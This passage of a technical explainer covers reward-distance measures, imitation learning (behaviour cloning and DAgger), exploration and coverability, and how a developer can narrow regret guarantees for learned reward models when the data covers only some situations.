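STARC has the highest correlation in both columns, but DARD comes close with its best norms. The choice of norms can matter more than the choice of adjustment, since EPIC's adjustment had a correlation of only 0.052 with one pair of norms. The highest correlation overall, 0.876, came from a variant that removes shaping but not the split between outcomes, so it is not strictly a STARC distance.

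These results provide little evidence about thin data, because the researchers knew both rewards on every transition and the environments were small enough to compute everything. The pairs are also less varied than one would expect from their number, since they came from 192 environments and included 16 steps along the line between the two rewards in each of 3,072 starting pairs.

A second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, where the researchers had to estimate STARC by sampling. They compared the task's true reward with four others:

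| Other reward | Expected relation to the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | Equivalent | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Similar | 1.26 |
| Random | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. If independent noise made up about 40% of each adjusted reward's variance, a distance of 0 would be measured as 0.90. The theorems apply to the exact distance, so an estimate this noisy can rank candidate rewards but cannot be used in the bound.

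### Logged rewards and language models

EPIC and DARD both need a reward function that the user can evaluate on any transition, but sometimes the user has only a list of logged transitions and their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid. The grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

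With so many gaps, shaping no longer cancels. Suppose a log for the machine contains each of its five possible transitions equally often. The machine is then worn one period later in a third of the records that start with a good machine, and in half of those that start with a worn one. EPIC's cancellation requires these shares to be equal. If we apply EPIC anyway, shaping with a score of 2 for a worn machine shifts some adjusted rewards relative to others by up to 0.57, although the task has not changed.

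Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds further averages to EPIC's first step to handle uneven samples. They report that rewards inferred from the same agent are more similar under this distance than under earlier ones, and rewards inferred from different agents are less similar. This is useful for classifying behaviour, which is a different goal from bounding regret.

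For a language model's reward model, the whole reply is one decision, so EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant for each prompt. What remains is the correlation between learned and true rewards over replies to the same prompt. With weights from the reference policy, the squared inequality from the first section gives a bound that is much tighter than EPIC's general one:

loss ≤ 2σD × (√C for the comparison policy + √C for the trained policy),

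where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference policy's replies and each C is an averaged density ratio. For the model that overrates C, this comes to 1.0, compared with an actual loss of 0.7. EPIC's general bound comes to about 2,300.

This version can be informative when optimisation is light. Best-of-16 sampling has a C of at most 16, whichever reward it uses. If the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.995, D is 0.05, and using the learned reward loses at most 0.8σ compared with using the true one. With roughly normal rewards, best-of-16 on the true reward gains about 1.8σ over a single draw, so best-of-16 on the learned reward still achieves more than half of that gain. The bound rises to 3.6σ if the correlation falls to 0.9, and to 6.3σ if the correlation stays at 0.995 but the number of draws rises to a thousand. In both cases the bound exceeds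 the whole gain from best-of-N on the true reward, so it doesn't guarantee that using the learned reward improves on a single draw.

As with Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, a developer has to estimate the correlation, and the correlation appears perfect if the sample contains no C.

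## Collecting the missing data or narrowing the claim

A developer whose guarantee fails these checks can collect the missing data or narrow the claim. New data helps most when the developer chooses where it comes from. In the three-action example, getting ten labels for C from the same source would take about 10,000 more records. The developer could instead request ten labels for C directly. If they averaged 0.1, the upper end of the 95% interval would be 0.53, below B's low estimate of 0.66, and the developer could rule C out.

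This works because the developer already suspects C. More often, nobody knows where the data is missing until the learner gets there.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

The simplest way to learn from an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a low error rate in those states can be misleading, because one mistake may take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

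Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the policy picks a wrong action in 1% of the states the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make one mistake on average. But it has a 63% chance of making at least one, and if it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the average is 37. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives an average of 29 for a milder case, such as repeating the previous symbol in a sequence made up of two symbols. After one error, the policy copies the wrong symbol until a second error switches it back. Their general bound on the extra cost is the error rate times the square of the number of steps. Here that is 100, the highest total cost possible if each step costs at most 1.

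Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

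The extra cost is then at most about u × (number of steps) × (error rate), where u is the most a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5 and an error rate of 1%, the bound for 100 steps is 5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and DAgger's bound is no better than the old one. The error rate in this bound is also harder to keep low, because it covers the states visited in every round, including early rounds when the learner performs poorly.

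Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a human steered and a linear controller learned from the screen image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In a Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of standing next to one.

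### When demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the penalty for long tasks is smaller than this analysis suggests. Let p be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. Both visit the same states until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever is in control, and the expert's demonstrations are enough to estimate it. The loss is at most p times the largest possible total reward.

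The number of demonstrations needed to make p small does not depend on the length of the task. If a candidate policy disagrees with the expert on at least one step in 10% of runs, it has a 0.9ⁿ chance of matching all of n demonstrations. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidates, one of which is the expert's policy. With 94 demonstrations, the chance that any candidate this bad matches every demonstration is below 5%, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000.

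This doesn't make an error rate of 1% per step harmless, since p could still be 63%. The argument also holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the candidates use the same parameters at every step. With 1,000 separate options for each of 100 steps, the same calculation would require about 6,600 demonstrations. When the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task's length.

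In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, losses did not grow with the length of the task. This is compatible with the kart results because the learner had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy, while the kart controller was a linear function of pixel colours and could hardly have matched a human driver exactly. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better than cloning on every set of candidates that meets their conditions.

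Interaction with the expert can still help in some cases. In one example, the expert never visits a particular state, but its advice there would show which of two policies it is following. Neither demonstrations nor DAgger reaches that state. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert's policy within a few episodes.

### Exploring before the reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for collecting data that works for any reward function chosen later. For each state and time step, the method assigns an artificial reward only for reaching that state at that time, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies, trying every action equally often at each target state, and records what happens.

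For S states, A actions and H steps, the resulting density ratio is at most 2SAH for every policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that is 400. The guarantee excludes states that no policy can reach with more than a small probability. In this example, that probability is 1 in 2,000 if the target is a regret of at most 1 on a scale of 10. Excluding these states is safe because together they can change a policy's return by at most 0.5, given rewards of at most 1 per step.

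Not knowing the reward in advance multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S. In this example, that raises it from 2,000 to 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for Jin and colleagues' own method is much larger, with two terms of 20 million and 200 billion episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes later methods for which the number of episodes needed grows more slowly with the number of steps. It also reports that a factor of log N can replace the extra factor of S if the data only has to serve N reward functions.

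### Coverability

A method that needs more data as the number of states grows is impractical when there are too many states to visit. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) replaces the number of states with coverability, the lowest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve.

Coverability at a given step equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair. If each pair's share of the data is proportional to its highest probability, no density ratio exceeds this sum. No other data can do better, because each share must be at least the pair's highest probability divided by the largest ratio allowed, and the shares add up to 1. The sum is 3 for actions A, B and C, although the actual log has a ratio of 1,000. For the robot whose images depend only on which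 of 25 squares it occupies, the sum is at most 100.

Xie and colleagues prove that if coverability is low, a learner that can act in the environment does not need to be given the ideal data. Their method keeps every candidate value function that fits the data so far and follows the policy of the one that predicts the highest return. The policy is good if that prediction is correct. Otherwise, it collects data that contradicts the prediction, and the learner can discard that candidate. Low coverability limits how often this can happen, because policies overlap so much in the states they visit that few can reach substantially new ones.

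The average regret per episode is at most about H√(C/T) after T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and with total reward between 0 and 1. With H = 10 steps and a coverability of C = 100, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.1 after a million episodes, regardless of the number of images. The theorem also requires completeness, the condition on candidate functions that fitted Q-iteration needs.

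Single-policy concentrability has no useful counterpart here, because some data distribution always covers the best policy perfectly. The best policy's own occupancy measure does so with a ratio of 1, even in the tree with a million endings, where no learner can find the best ending quickly. A log that covers the best policy helps an offline learner because it already contains the right path, but an online learner can't work out where to look from the fact that such a log could exist. Xie and colleagues show that even coverage of every policy is not enough if it is measured by Bellman residuals instead of density ratios.

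Their method is hard to run in practice because it has to search all the surviving candidates. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) gives an exploration objective that standard training methods can optimise. The objective uses an averaged density ratio and gives little weight to states that are hard to reach. The resulting error bound is the squared inequality from the first section with slightly larger constants, plus a small term for those states.

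### Asking the expert in new places

Exploration can also fill gaps in demonstrations. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) lets the learner explore an unknown environment and see what the expert would do in each state it reaches. The method, AceIRL, calculates how uncertain the reward is at each state-action pair. It then chooses the exploration policy that should most reduce the uncertainty relevant to policies that might be optimal, runs it for some episodes and repeats.

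The table gives the average number of samples needed to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Method | Four paths | Double chain | Random environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free queries, spread evenly | 1,900 | 1,980 | 22 |
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 | 21 |
| Going where uncertainty is highest now | 24,180 | 16,240 | 23 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 | 22 |

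AceIRL clearly beats random exploration in the first two environments, where some states take many steps to reach, but makes no difference in the third. Simply heading for the greatest uncertainty can be worse than moving at random. AceIRL has the same worst-case bound as evenly spread free queries, but it needed nearly six times as many samples in the first two environments.

### Repeated rounds of preferences

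For text, coverability is as large as the number of possible replies, so a guarantee has to rely on features that replies share. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, collect comparisons in rounds. In each round, one policy maximizes the current reward model's score minus a KL penalty. A second policy stays close to the first but makes the difference in reward between their replies as uncertain as possible. People compare replies from the two, and the developer refits the reward model. HyPO also samples from the current policy, but it collects no new judgments.

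With d features, the total number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε is proportional to d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithms, where γ is again small if some replies are much better than others. For 10 features, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a regret of 0.1, this is about 260,000 comparisons, ignoring the constant and logarithms. The starting data doesn't have to cover anything. If it already covers the best policy well, the second policy can be the reference policy.

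Xiong and colleagues' theory assumes that reward is linear in known features. They note that estimating uncertainty for neural networks in general is an open problem, so developers use substitutes, such as an earlier version of the model or the best of several samples as the second policy. In the paper's main experiments, the offline methods had about 77,000 comparisons from the start, while the iterative methods started with 25,000 and collected another 52,000 during training. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods beat DPO. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, judged the replies, so these experiments don't test whether human raters can reliably judge unfamiliar replies.

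### Situations that nobody should visit

All these methods learn about a bad action by taking it. When people rate replies before anyone uses them, ten labels for C take only the raters' time, but if C is a drug, ten patients have to take it. AceIRL would have to leave some ill patients untreated if it were applied to the doctor who always treats them. DAgger's kart went back to the middle of the track after each fall, but a real car would not. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to take control part of the time during data collection, which reduces the danger but also leaves fewer mistakes to learn from.

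Rare disasters cause a different problem. Jin and colleagues can ignore a state that no policy reaches more than once in 2,000 runs, because the reward there is at most 1. A disaster in that state with a reward of −10,000 would change the average return by up to 5. The developer could rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, but the target error would then shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the main term of the bound would grow by a factor of 100 million.

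A simulator makes visits safe and cheap. Lindner and colleagues call free queries about any state and action unrealistic in practice, and a simulator that answers them brings its own errors. Suppose its probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1 percentage point for any set of outcomes, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The simulated return can then be wrong by up to

γ × 0.01 × 10/(1 − γ) = 0.9,

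on a scale of 10, because each step's error can affect the value of everything that follows, which is at most 10. The 1-point limit has to hold for the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. If people tuned the simulator on the old log, its accuracy there is least certain where the log is thin, so the coverage assumption is now an assumption about the simulator.

### Restating the guarantee

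A developer who can't collect the missing data can restrict the guarantee to policies or situations that the existing data covers. In the three-action example, the original claim was that optimising the learned reward gives nearly the best possible result. But with an average error of 0.0009 and density ratios of 10.1 for the best policy and 1,000 for the chosen one, the bound on regret is 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

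Restricting the policy to actions that make up at least 1% of the log leaves A and B. No density ratio can then exceed 10.1, so the regret relative to the best choice between A and B is at most 2 × 10.1 × 0.0009, or about 0.018. The caps and penalties described earlier restrict the policy similarly, but they allow C a small probability, whereas this rule excludes C.

The 0.018 applies only to prompts like those in the log. To use the system more widely, the developer needs a detector that flags unfamiliar prompts and a fallback action for them, such as passing the prompt to a person. Suppose that:

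- 5% of prompts in use are unfamiliar.
- The detector flags 90% of unfamiliar prompts, and 2% of familiar ones by mistake.
- The fallback has a true reward of at least 0.5 on any prompt.

False alarms cost at most 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per familiar prompt, which brings the bound there to 0.028. The guarantee becomes:

> On familiar prompts, the system's average true reward is within 0.028 of the best choice between A and B. On at least 90% of unfamiliar prompts, its true reward is at least 0.5. There is no guarantee for the remaining unfamiliar prompts, which are at most 0.5% of all prompts, or for any comparison with C.

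Each number in this statement needs its own evidence. The detector's 90% is the hardest to support, because a developer can test it only on the kinds of unfamiliar prompt that someone has thought of. To build one possible detector, a developer could train five reward models and flag replies on which they disagree. This detector would miss C if all five models overrated C by the same amount. Xiong and colleagues describe a similar use of five models to lower uncertain scores.

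The share of flagged prompts is a partial check during use. The figures above imply about 64 flags per thousand prompts. If the count rises to 120, about 11% of prompts are now unfamiliar, and the 0.5% in the guarantee has become 1.1%. A Good–Turing estimate made from the old log would not show this change. A steady count is weaker evidence, because prompts the detector misses don't raise it.

In tasks with many steps, the fallback has to work from wherever the system is when the detector reacts. Stopping, for example, is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Ross and colleagues' u measures the added cost of a mistake when an expert takes over afterwards. In the 100-step task, the cloned policy makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs, so its average cost could be as high as 63 if one mistake can ruin a run. If an expert takes over straight after the first mistake and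 u is 5, the average cost is at most 3.2. Even a 0.1% chance per step of an undetected departure means that about 10% of 100-step runs contain one.

### Evidence for relying on generalisation

If the developer wants to keep the wider claim and trust the learned reward in cases the data does not cover, the developer should state the assumption that allows this as part of the guarantee. For example, the assumption could be that reward is linear in two features, or that it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. It helps to have an independent reason to believe the assumption, such as a physical law that applies to both logged and unlogged cases.

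The developer can test such an assumption by leaving out whole groups of cases instead of random records. Suppose the log contains 20 kinds of prompt, and the developer trains 20 reward models, leaving out a different kind each time. Suppose also that every model predicts well on the kind it has not seen. If new kinds of prompt resemble a random draw from the same source as these 20, the chance of failure on the next kind is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Adding more records of the same 20 kinds would not lower that figure.

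But an optimiser does not choose at random, so the developer also needs labels for the optimised policy's outputs. If people check 300 independent outputs and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. In the three-action example, even ten labels would almost certainly expose the mistake, because full optimisation picks C every time. The developer has to repeat this check, like the count of unseen outputs, after any further optimisation.
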